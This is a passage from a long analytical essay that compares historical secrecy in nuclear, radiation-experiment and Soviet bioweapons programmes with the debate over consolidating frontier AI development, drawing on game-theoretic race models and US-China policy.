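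Some people inside the programme objected. Hoylande Young, who handled declassification at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, asked the AEC in July 1947 to reconsider. She reported that the laboratory's biology and health directors saw no harm to the national interest. Young and one of the directors, J. J. Nickson, had signed Szilard's petition urging the country's leaders to think harder about the bomb. Nickson had also served on Franck's committee, but he was an author of the report on the Chicago injections, an experiment that left no record of its patients' consent.

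In the same year the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set strict rules for new experiments. Researchers needed some reason to expect the treatment to help the patient, and by November they also needed the patient's informed consent in writing. Seventeen of the 18 plutonium injections came before Wilson's letters, and all 17 met neither rule. The AEC then released information only about past experiments that met the rules, which became a reason not to tell earlier patients what had happened to them.

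Wright Langham of Los Alamos and his colleagues compiled the results in a 1950 report, and safety officers widely relied on the figures to protect plutonium workers. The public could not get the report until 1971, and then only by asking for it. ACHRE found that although a 1951 executive order had limited classification to national security, officials reportedly still cited bad publicity in the early 1970s as a reason to withhold details.

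AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes ACHRE's judgement that the radiation probably did less harm than the initial secrecy and the government's later failure to be honest. Nobody can measure lost trust the way scientists estimate a dose, so the comparison rests on judgement. ACHRE's view fits Hanford, where the loss of trust is easier to document than any extra disease.

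### How long the secrets lasted

The dates below run from an event, or the start of a programme, to the first substantial public account or official admission. The 1947 memorandum became public in December 1994, according to Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994). The figure for wartime leaks comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). The date for the Szilard petition is the one stamped on its covering letter, though people involved had already described the petition in print.

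| Hidden matter | When it happened | When it became public | Delay | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the Manhattan Project | From 1942 | August 1945 | 3 years | Truman's announcement after Hiroshima |
| Franck Report, in censored form | June 1945 | May 1946 | 11 months | A request by one of its authors |
| Szilard petition's covering letter | July 1945 | November 1961 | 16 years | Official declassification |
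| More than 1,500 wartime leak investigations | 1942–1945 | July 2014 | About 69 years | Official declassification |
| Plutonium injections | 1945–1947 | 1976; names of patients in 1993 | About 30 years; 46 or more for the names | Journalists |
| Memorandum on lawsuits and public opinion | April 1947 | December 1994 | 47 years | Presidential committee |
| Green Run at Hanford | December 1949 | 1986 | 36 years | Release of documents under local pressure |
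| Large losses of mercury at Oak Ridge | Mainly the 1950s | 1983 | About 30 years | A small newspaper's freedom of information request |
| Explosion at Mayak | September 1957 | 1976; Soviet admission in 1989 | 19 years; 32 for the admission | An exiled scientist, then political reform |
| Soviet biological weapons programme | From 1973 | 1992 | 19 years | A defector in 1989, then a change of regime |
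| Military cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths | April 1979 | May 1992 | 13 years | Change of regime |
| Secret court orders for Americans' telephone records | From May 2006 | June 2013 | 7 years | A contractor's leak |

This list includes only secrets that came out, so we can't tell from it how long a typical one lasts. Some also leaked in parts. Western newspapers were discussing Sverdlovsk within a year, and American doctors and officials knew about the injections long before the public did. The Franck Report took the longest to emerge in full. Army censors had removed several purely political passages before publication, including a sentence that Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, made out under the ink in 2014. In that sentence, the scientists feared that other nations would see the United States as "a nascent Germany", although Wellerstein isn't quite certain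 of the word "nascent".

After thirty years there is seldom anyone left to hold responsible. Herbert Parker, who ran radiation protection at Hanford during the Green Run, died in 1984, two years before the plant's neighbours heard about the release. The AEC had feared a lawsuit in 1947, but it was 1996 when the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people whom researchers had injected with plutonium or uranium. Taxpayers paid for decisions that other people had made half a century earlier.

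### The case for the defence

The wartime project had some democratic authority. Roosevelt, an elected president, approved the first uranium research in October 1939 because he did not want Hitler alone to have atomic bombs, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). He also approved the project's expansion, and leaders of both parties in Congress agreed to hide its funding. An ordinary budget debate in 1942 would have revealed to Germany that the Americans thought a bomb was possible, which few critics of the secrecy would have wanted.

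This is a good argument for hiding the project from Germany, but a weaker one for keeping the Franck Report from Stimson, who already knew every secret in it. The authority was also weaker than it sounds, because Americans re-elected Roosevelt in November 1944 without knowing about the bomb. Truman, who was elected vice president with him, did not get a full briefing until almost two weeks after Roosevelt died.

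ACHRE accepted that many secrets were justified at first, but criticised officials for rarely asking when the justification would run out. In November 1945 a committee of scientists advising Groves had said that disclosure was in the country's long-term interest, by which they meant years, not decades. In practice, papers that started secret often just stayed secret.

Defenders can also point out that the American record became public without a revolution. The Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust* describes a website with nearly 300,000 pages on the radiation experiments, including about 7,000 documents that officials declassified for the purpose. Russians, by contrast, learned most of what they know about their own programmes during or after the Soviet collapse, and parts of the biological weapons sites remain closed to outsiders.

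The American record is only as complete as the files officials wrote and kept. In late 1993 Congress's auditors counted 13 deliberate releases of radiation, but the departments of defence and energy found many more when they searched their files more thoroughly. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that agencies had often failed to keep the records people would need to learn what had happened to their health.

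### Where later oversight worked

Outsiders gained power over the weapons plants in the 1980s. After the news about mercury, environmental groups sued, and in 1984 a federal judge ruled that the Oak Ridge weapons plant had to obey ordinary hazardous waste law. The Department of Energy had argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plant. In 1988 Congress created an independent safety board for the weapons plants. The board can't shut a plant down, but it publishes its recommendations and the energy secretary has to answer them in public.

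The following June, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Plutonium work there stopped the same year and never resumed. The contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. To enforce the law on waste, the agents needed it to apply inside the plant and needed a reason to investigate that did not depend on the cooperation of the people running the programme, but they did not need to publish any weapon designs.

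ACHRE had the advantage of investigating the government with the president's support, so agencies had to search their files for it. It also held its meetings in public and let people see its draft chapters. One of its staff admitted, in the National Association of Science Writers' *White House Report Survives Release Without An Embargo*, that reporters sometimes misread raw data, but he thought the additional comments on the drafts were well worth it.

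Overseers who work in secret have a more mixed record, even with legal powers that METR's staff at Anthropic lack. After the NSA's abuses of the 1960s and 1970s, Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and a court to approve surveillance for foreign intelligence. The committees and the court knew about the NSA's later collection of telephone records, and the court approved it repeatedly from 2006. Two senators on the intelligence committee warned in 2011 that the government was interpreting the law in a way that would shock the public, but secrecy rules kept them from explaining how.

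Ordinary courts could not help much either. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government had monitored them. Four months later, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order covering millions of Verizon customers. The American Civil Liberties Union was one of those customers, so it could now sue. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and within a month Congress voted to end it.

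## Does having fewer developers prevent a race?

The officials who hid the bomb from Congress were thinking of a rival, first Germany and later the Soviet Union. People who want a single AI project also worry about rivalry, and they expect a merger to make developers more careful. Economists and philosophers have examined this reasoning in mathematical models. It can also be tested against the four years after 1945 when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons.

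### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

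A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level *s*, and one considers cutting its own by 0.01. The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* times the enmity *e*, so the expected gain is 0.01 × *se*/µ. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is 0.01/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, they choose full safety.

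When µ and enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80 per cent. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness and has less reason to be careful. A lone team takes no risk because it has nobody to beat.

Enmity has the same effect in the formula as the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 run the same 50 per cent risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. A merger could therefore fail to reduce the risk if the remaining teams hated each other more.

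The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with enmity at 1. When µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the whole difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When µ is 2, it gains only half that difference, so dropping precautions gives it less of an advantage.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
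|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak is tempted to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind is tempted to cut its own precautions.

Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. With enmity at 0.5, µ at 5 and each team knowing only its own ability, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to come first out of five. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that reducing the number of teams helps in most situations.

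The model leaves out a lot. The teams choose only once, so none can see a rival slow down and do the same. The team with the best score always wins and takes the whole prize.

### What later models changed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, included luck in their model, so a weaker state sometimes wins. Two states that learn they are far apart compete less, while two that learn they are close cut safety drastically. When luck matters a lot, the first effect is larger, and public knowledge of each side's ability is safer than secrecy. When a small lead nearly decides the race, secrecy is safer. In their main example, secrecy becomes safer when a lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

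Rivals can also escape a race if they can respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop for good at any time. Once the danger is high enough relative to the profits from going further, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did. If each can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because whoever stops first knows that the rival will follow. But both may continue until disaster if news of a stop travels slowly, or if each thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops.

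A race can get worse when firms know that a competitor is strong, but they can end it if they know the competitor has stopped. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that, at moderate levels of trust, quicker detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay before rivals can observe what a firm can do internally, as happens with unreleased AI models.

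Other economists have studied the number of firms directly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. It also finds that, when the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect to be worse off once somebody succeeds. Consolidation helps in some of the paper's cases but not all. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes the opposite problem, in which firms hold back so that a rival will release a risky product first and they can learn from its experience.

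Even a frightening danger may not stop a race by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that if a catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser equally, its size cancels out when a developer compares winning with losing, so the developer races as if the danger did not exist. This result depends on the developer believing that its actions don't change the chance of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concerns two countries that can either pause completely or race with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. In this case, self-interest alone can favour a pause, especially when neither country is confident of winning.

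Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares a race with an agreed pace. In the scenario, three companies start with AI that automates the engineering side of AI research and end with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each may devote to making models more capable, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit disappears.

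These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. If competition really is that strong, which the calculation assumes, three separate companies could become much safer under a binding speed limit without merging. Requiring each of them to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research would help much less, leaving the risk at 54 per cent.

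Evidence about how people behave in such a race is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players took more risks when they were losing. That fits the theory, but the researchers found the pattern while exploring their data, without having planned to test for it. The risks in the experiment also fell only on the player who took them, whereas a dangerous AI could also harm others.

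### The German bomb

All these models include a real rival, but the Manhattan Project began as a race against a competitor that had largely withdrawn before the race was under way.

German chemists discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and refugee physicists who knew their former colleagues' abilities feared a German bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with Leo Szilard, warning Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The letter led to a small committee and $6,000 for experiments, though popular accounts often treat it as the start of the Manhattan Project. The British MAUD report of 1941, which judged a bomb practical, did much more to persuade the American government to pay for one. The MAUD Committee was also worried about Germany.

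The German army funded uranium research from 1939, but early in 1942 its weapons office concluded that the work would not affect the outcome of the war and gave up control of it. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years, and asked for only a modest budget. Research on a reactor continued, but Germany never built the plants that a bomb required. The historian Mark Walker attributes the main decision to the army and dates it before June, though some retellings have Hitler personally rejecting a bomb that month. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the German programme did not get far.

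The United States committed itself to the huge plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford in the months after the German army lost interest in an atomic bomb. American officials had no reliable source to tell them this. As late as June 1944, a few of the troops landing in Normandy carried radiation detectors in case the Germans had contaminated the beaches. British intelligence already doubted that Germany had a large programme, but Groves preferred to assume the worst. In November 1944, an American mission following the armies through Europe found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had done.

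Germany had in effect stopped work on a bomb, but the Allies could not see this, and firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep racing when they cannot see that a rival has stopped. The project continued even after the news arrived. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after hearing that the Germans had given up, and agreed to tell his colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland. No other scientist left because Germany had given up. By then the army had spent well over a billion dollars, the war with Japan was continuing, and many of the physicists wanted to find out whether the bomb would work.

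Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's remark in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. He was speaking with hindsight; in 1939 or 1941, ignoring the possibility of a German bomb risked leaving Hitler with the only one. The Allies' mistaken belief that they were in a race is easier to criticise in 1943 and 1944, when they could have tried harder to find out whether Germany was still competing.

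It is less clear how much the fear reduced safety. Hanford is a better example than the first bomb test, which Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. The plant released so much iodine partly because it cut cooling time by a few months. The bomb test went ahead despite Teller's worry about igniting the atmosphere, but Bethe had found ignition extremely unlikely in 1942.

### The missile gap

The same mistake happened in the late 1950s, this time about missiles that could carry a nuclear bomb between continents. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. A month later, the Gaither Committee warned President Eisenhower that American bombers might soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959.

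The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He apparently hoped the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete, but they sped up instead. By 1961 the United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

American officials learned this gradually. A June 1961 estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. By September, after more photographs from the new spy satellites, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, later recalled that it had fallen to exactly four, which matches the true number but is more precise than the official estimate.

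As with the German bomb, the United States kept building after it learned that the missile gap did not exist. It had over 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. Desmond Ball, who studied the Kennedy administration's decisions on missile numbers, attributed the total largely to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force and Congress. The Soviet Union then began a large build-up of its own, so the mistaken belief in a gap helped to start a race.

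Each country had only one government, but people within it disagreed. The US Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength. The Army and Navy, which were competing with it for money, gave much lower estimates that turned out to be closer to the truth. A single AI project might also contain factions that would gain from exaggerating a foreign threat, and it would help to have others with an interest in exposing the exaggeration.

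Governments have also underestimated their rivals, as Groves did with the Soviet bomb. Secrecy produces both kinds of mistake, but underestimating a rival doesn't lead a government to rush. These two overestimates each led a government to build dangerous weapons sooner than it otherwise would have.

### Four years without a competitor

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It built them slowly at first. Many of the scientists went home, and by the end of 1947 the country had only 13 bombs. This fits the idea that a leader with a comfortable advantage can safely slow down.

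The government also considered giving up the bomb. In January 1946 the Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led its advisory group, which included Oppenheimer. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, finished that March, proposed an international body called the Atomic Development Authority.

The group rejected a treaty that relied on inspectors alone. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, so inspectors would have to follow every gram of material through national plants whose managers might be hiding some. The group proposed that the Authority instead own all the uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Any nation mining uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also do its own research, because the group thought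 people who only enforced rules would fall behind the technology and fail to recognise new dangers.

According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the plan depended heavily on uranium being scarce. Other countries might learn how a bomb works, but they could not make one without ore. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have plants too. Governments would run only the activities that the group considered safe, using "denatured" material that supposedly could not fuel a bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, such denaturing is not technically possible.

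President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present an American plan to the United Nations. According to the US Department of Energy's history on OSTI, the original plan deliberately left out punishment to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch kept much of the design but called for guaranteed punishment for violations, which no country could veto. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with another plan five days later.

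| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and dangerous plants | International ownership | International control of the dangerous plants; private firms could do the mining and refining | National ownership |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end of a series of stages | Handed over at the end, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
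| Punishment | Left open | Swift and certain, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws |
| Veto in the Security Council | Not the focus | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The veto mattered little, though much of the argument was about it. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whether or not it had vetoed a resolution. The order of the stages was a more serious problem. The Soviet Union had two things to bargain with, because the United States didn't know about its research or its uranium deposits. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal the deposits first, while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away.

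### Why the plans failed

Soviet leaders were not bargaining in good faith either. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's files. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, complained that his country looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. This made the Soviet position easier to defend in public, but Stalin did not pause the crash bomb programme he had ordered in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

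In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress.

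Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to drop its bombs, which Stalin feared. Many American officials supported international control only as long as they had to give up nothing for it. The United States was sending most of its army home and relying on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Europe. The two countries were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe think better negotiators would probably have failed too, though the outcome might have been different if Stalin had died in 1945.

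Zaidi and Dafoe's case is strong for 1946, but it doesn't rule out an earlier agreement. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project before anyone had a bomb, and they refused. Stalin already knew of the project through his spies, so the refusal kept little from him and probably added to his distrust. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe give good reasons to doubt that he would have let foreign inspectors in, even if he had been told earlier.

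The American lead made agreement harder. Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was almost exactly right. Most policymakers expected the monopoly to last much longer and saw no urgent need to trade it away. Several generals wanted to defend it by attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe think the government held back partly because the public was tired of war, and partly because the United States had few bombs and did not know where the Soviet plants were.

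The slow pace ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and broke the American monopoly. Oppenheimer and the other scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a hydrogen bomb, but in January 1950 Truman ordered work on it to continue. The two countries together had more than 100 bombs in 1949 and more than 10,000 ten years later. Having a single developer had reduced the pressure to hurry only until another country caught up, and the United States could not have prevented others from catching up without a war or an agreement.

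### Merging the American AI companies

An American merger would end the race among the companies that are closest to each other, but not the race with China. The Armstrong model gives a rough idea of when the change would be worthwhile. Suppose that five American developers and one Chinese developer don't know anyone's ability, including their own, that µ is 1, and that the enmity between them is 0.3. The model then gives a 44 per cent chance of disaster. If the Americans merge and enmity stays at 0.3, that risk falls to zero. If the merger turns a commercial contest into a national one and raises enmity above 0.9, the risk is higher than before. Nobody can measure enmity, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off.

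Hostility would probably rise. An executive who loses to another American company loses money and prestige, but many officials in Washington and Beijing think that losing this race would leave their country at the other's mercy. Much would depend on whether Chinese leaders believed that the merged project's leaders intended to slow down.

The best Chinese models are close to the best American ones on some measures, but China has much less computing power. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared the two countries' best models on a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The American lead shrank from 9 per cent in January 2024 to under 2 per cent in February 2025. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is now about three months behind, though the gap on the Intelligence Index has grown. A 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters by Epoch AI found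 that the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China had 15 per cent.

This difference matters a great deal in the models. If training methods decide the race, the two countries are nearly level, which is the most dangerous position when each knows the other's strength. If computing power decides it, the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead, and rushing because a Chinese chat model scores well would be a serious mistake. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, warns that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard tends to leave a risky technology alone until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the work as showing that a wider gap increases the danger when the two sides are bitter enemies.

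Americans know far more about Chinese AI than they knew about German physics in 1942, because Chinese companies publish papers and release weights that anyone can test. They know much less about those companies' unreleased models or any secret government work. Chinese officials can test American products too, but they could not test models that the United States kept in a guarded national project.

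By the end of 2025, talks between the American and Chinese governments had not limited how fast either country could develop AI or let either inspect the other's work. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later China proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

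Leading developers say they would slow down if everyone did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Judging by their model, the first step is to give each side a way to notice quickly if the other starts again, and enough trust to believe that the other might really stop.

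American companies could agree on a pace without merging, but so far they have agreed only on safeguards. On 29 September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the pace of development, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. The audits could still reduce the danger at any given pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on whether such voluntary measures work over the long term.

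A binding American limit would work best if China accepted one too, and the negotiators would face some of the problems Baruch did. One side would have to disclose or give up something first. Inspectors who could confirm that a data centre was not training a forbidden model might also learn how the permitted ones worked. Zaidi and Dafoe think limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. They add that a country gains little from more bombs once it is sure it could retaliate after an attack, whereas nobody has identified a level of AI at which a further lead stops being useful.

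The leader could offer to share other discoveries with a country that is behind if that country agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* analyses this bargain. President Eisenhower tried it in 1953 with Atoms for Peace, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they promised not to build weapons. The programme led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors still check nuclear plants. According to Summerscales, the programme also helped some countries, including India, towards a bomb. An AI version would carry a similar risk, because much of what helps a developer make a model safe and reliable also helps make it more useful.

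## Did open development do better? Genetic engineering and cryptography

Every nuclear bomb programme was secret, so there is no open one to compare them with. Genetic engineering and cryptography allow a closer comparison because open and secret groups worked on the same techniques in the same years.

### Biologists halt their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of his students described the plan while taking a course at another laboratory, and Robert Pollack, a biologist there, called Berg to object. Berg postponed the experiment. In a compartmentalised programme, the student would not have been allowed to tell Pollack about the plan.

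By 1973 biologists could easily join DNA from different species to make what they called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter naming the experiments that worried them most, such as giving bacteria DNA from tumour viruses or new resistance to antibiotics, and asking scientists everywhere to hold off on them. Nobody could enforce the request, but researchers seem to have respected it.

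The halt lasted until about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records almost unanimous agreement that every experiment needed adequate physical and biological containment. Physical containment means barriers such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological containment means using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Stricter containment could allow more dangerous work. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued guidelines along these lines, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4.

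The people who wrote the Asilomar rules also wanted to get back to their experiments. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls the attendees an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists. Five biologists organised the meeting and, with the participants' agreement, redrafted its statement afterwards. They kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The journalists had promised to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Laboratory technicians and neighbours, who would share the risk, had no representatives. Outsiders did have some influence, since by several accounts the scientists became more willing to accept strict rules after lawyers warned them that accident victims could sue.

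### Cambridge holds its own hearings

Because the plans were public, people left out of the Asilomar conference could still intervene. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for the riskier experiments. Some Harvard biologists objected, a local weekly newspaper covered the story, and the city council held two crowded hearings. In MIT's recording *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations that the public would not understand.

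On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a doctor and a former councillor but nobody who did the research. After months of study, the board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. The council agreed early in 1977 and rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

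The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money. The Cambridge City Council's ordinance applied them to everyone in the city, including private companies, and added local requirements. It did not drive the industry away. Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square, though having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped.

Scientists also tested whether the original fear was justified. In work published in 1979, government researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules that year. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism that escaped from one of these laboratories. The precautions may have worked, or the danger may always have been small, but either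 way biologists lost little from the delay.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, but at the end of 1971, during the talks, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines. Including the parts run by ministries, the programme had 40 to 50 research and production sites.

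Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put its staff at about 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers, and the whole programme's at about 70,000. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports his figures and describes the main aim from 1984 as making plague and other diseases resistant to Western antibiotics. The planners also wanted factories that could produce germs by the tonne if war threatened. Alibek's figures are one defector's estimate, and some of Biopreparat's staff made ordinary drugs and vaccines.

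Soviet biology had fallen behind, and its leading scientists wanted money for modern genetics. Zilinskas (2016) argues in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that they got it by telling the country's leaders that the Americans were turning genetic engineering into weapons, although the scientists had no great interest in weapons. The United States had ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but KGB officers told new staff that it was continuing, and most of the new staff had no way to check.

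Until 1971, the FBI and the US Army encouraged the same false belief by using a double agent to tell the Soviets that the American programme continued in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that these messages did not affect the Soviet decision to break the treaty. Even so, they show how two closed organisations can mislead each other when nobody outside can correct them.

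Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. British and American leaders then privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it as many as fifteen times. He knew that the programme existed but denied it. Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted to it only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

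The two systems also dealt differently with people who broke the rules. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had approved it for their experiment. The journal *Science* reported this within months, and a Senate committee questioned the scientists. In 1984 a Soviet scientist allegedly stole an antibiotic-resistant strain of tularaemia, a dangerous infection, from a military laboratory and took it to his new job at Biopreparat. Tests identified the strain, but senior officials covered up the theft, according to a colleague's memoir described in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

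Biopreparat differed in its aim as well as its secrecy, since it set out to make germs more dangerous. Openness in the West did nothing to stop it and gave it some help. Soviet scientists could read American genetics journals, and some attended Asilomar. Leitenberg adds that the Soviets learned from books by a leader of the American wartime programme, and apparently copied bomb designs from details that the Pentagon had carelessly published. He also found that in 1990, after almost two decades of secret genetic engineering, the Soviet stockpile still contained no genetically modified strains.

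### Inventing public-key encryption twice

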